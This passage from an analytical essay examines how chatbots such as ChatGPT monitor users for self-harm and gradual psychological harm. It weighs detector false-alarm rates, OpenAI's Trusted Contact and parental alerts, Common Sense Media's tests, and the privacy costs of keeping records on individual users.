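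The study's false-alarm rates vary widely with the threshold. With a threshold chosen on an unrelated dataset, the simple version flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in one sample. When the researchers instead set the threshold to allow at most 1% false alarms on 1,000 ordinary conversations, the best network still caught every harmful conversation in its test set. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but some of the other figures need checking. For one version of the detector, the false-alarm rate is 0% in the text but 60% in a table.

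Attacks are also easier to detect than slow psychological harm. Akpinar and colleagues point out that an attack has an adversary, a clear criterion for success and an identifiable point of failure. A user who is becoming dependent may have no hidden aim, and the harm may not occur at any particular message.

### Trusted Contact and parental alerts

With dozens of false alarms for each true one, the response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. The safety summaries trigger a mild response, only making ChatGPT more cautious. OpenAI also has a system that contacts another person, which adults must opt into.

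OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If an automated system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, and OpenAI aims for this review to take under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in with the user.

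The message contains no transcripts or details of the chat. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves. These protections make Trusted Contact a good model for responding to a possible crisis. But it doesn't show that OpenAI can detect a slow decline, because a single conversation could trigger an alert.

Human review is also practical only if alarms are very rare. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have more than 10 million unnecessary cases to read.

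Common Sense Media also tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and posed as teenagers in crisis for a few minutes to an hour. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but no parent account received an alert. In separate tests that lasted weeks, two accounts sent 792 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to require crisis resources, which produced four alerts. Two arrived within an hour, one three hours after the first crisis-level message, and one three days after it.

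Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. That would be a strange design for acute danger, and the tests don't establish it. The new accounts were on the free plan, while at least some of the alerts came from a paid account. OpenAI also told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and only some of the new accounts had been linked that long.

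A system without memory could produce the same pattern. If it sent an alert for one serious message in 200, about the rate in the longer tests, a dozen new accounts sending 20 such messages each would have a 30% chance of triggering no alerts between them. Whatever the explanation, the system missed explicit statements that a parent would expect it to catch.

It also matters who receives an alert. One test persona, Amara, is a 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and says he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting the linked parent could put a real child in her position in more danger. Trusted Contact largely avoids this problem by letting users choose who is alerted, but it is only for adults.

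Legal requirements may also lead companies to add alarms. In 2025 California moved to require AI chatbots to flag suicidal users and redirect them to emergency help, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. A company could meet such a requirement by checking each conversation separately. Companion-chatbot laws elsewhere may go further, but a law requiring companies to follow users over time would be much more intrusive, and it would have to specify what companies may record and for how long.

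### The case against watching individuals

The case for intervening is easiest to make when someone's life is at risk. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) recounts the death of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it did not report the danger either, which a human therapist would have had to do. However, people choose to see a therapist knowing about this duty, while most chatbot users have agreed to nothing similar beyond the terms of service.

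A record of someone's worst moments is sensitive even if the company already stores the conversations it came from, because it puts in one place what a hacker, a court or an abusive partner would otherwise have to search months of chats to find. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the results of their detectors, restricting access to them, and deleting them when they are no longer needed. They also say nobody should use the results to judge a particular user, which would rule out using their detectors in most user-level monitors.

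A running score would reveal less about the user than a written summary, because the company would only have to keep one number and the date of the last update. But neither the user nor a reviewer could tell from the number why it was high, so mistakes would be harder to correct than in a summary.

Another risk is that a record kept for one purpose will be used for another. OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies. Separately, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that its human reviewers consider patterns of behavior over time when deciding whether to ban an account, and that the company notifies the police when a threat to others is imminent and credible. It made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is a tiny number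 for a service of ChatGPT's size, but users who confide something violent can't know whether it will lead to a better reply, a ban or a police referral.

That uncertainty could make people confide less. Someone might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, or take them to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. It could also be hard to see in a monitor's data, because a user who stops confiding can look like one who is recovering. A trial could test this by varying how prominently the service explains its monitoring, then asking users in a private survey what they chose not to tell the chatbot.

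The false-alarm figures most directly support the objection that monitors will wrongly label some users. People who write about dark subjects for good reasons, such as novelists, nurses and the recently bereaved, are especially likely to be among the 40 false alarms. The number of people wrongly flagged also grows over time. If 1% of unaffected users trigger a false alarm each month and the errors are independent, about 11% will have triggered at least one after a year.

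How much these false alarms matter depends on the response. With 40 false alarms for every true one, an intervention is worthwhile only if it helps the affected user more than it harms the other 40 people combined. A suggestion to take a break or talk to a friend could easily pass this test, because it would mildly annoy the others for a few seconds, but a call to the police would almost certainly fail it. When conversations are correlated, there are 220 false alarms for every true one, and even a mildly insulting message might do more harm than good.

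People should also be able to challenge a label. OpenAI says users can appeal a ban, but its announcement of the safety summaries mentions no way to read or correct a summary. Some summaries will be wrong, since their average factuality score was 4.34 out of 5.

OpenAI can argue that the summaries are narrow in scope, last for a limited time and lead to mild responses. I find this defense fairly convincing for acute danger, but it would be much less convincing for dependence or belief drift. Monitoring for those harms requires a wide range of ordinary conversations, a baseline from before the trouble began and months of records. A change in someone's political or religious views could easily look like belief drift, and few people would want a company to keep a score of such changes.

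A monitor that follows one user would have to rely more on consent. A user could agree in advance to a monitor that tracks a few things they have chosen, such as late-night use or how often they ask for reassurance, and reports only to them. False alarms would then do little harm, and the user could compare the results with what they know about their own life. But the people who need the monitor most might not sign up, and someone in the middle of a delusion might switch it off. Offering it when people open an account would at least let them decide before anything has gone wrong.
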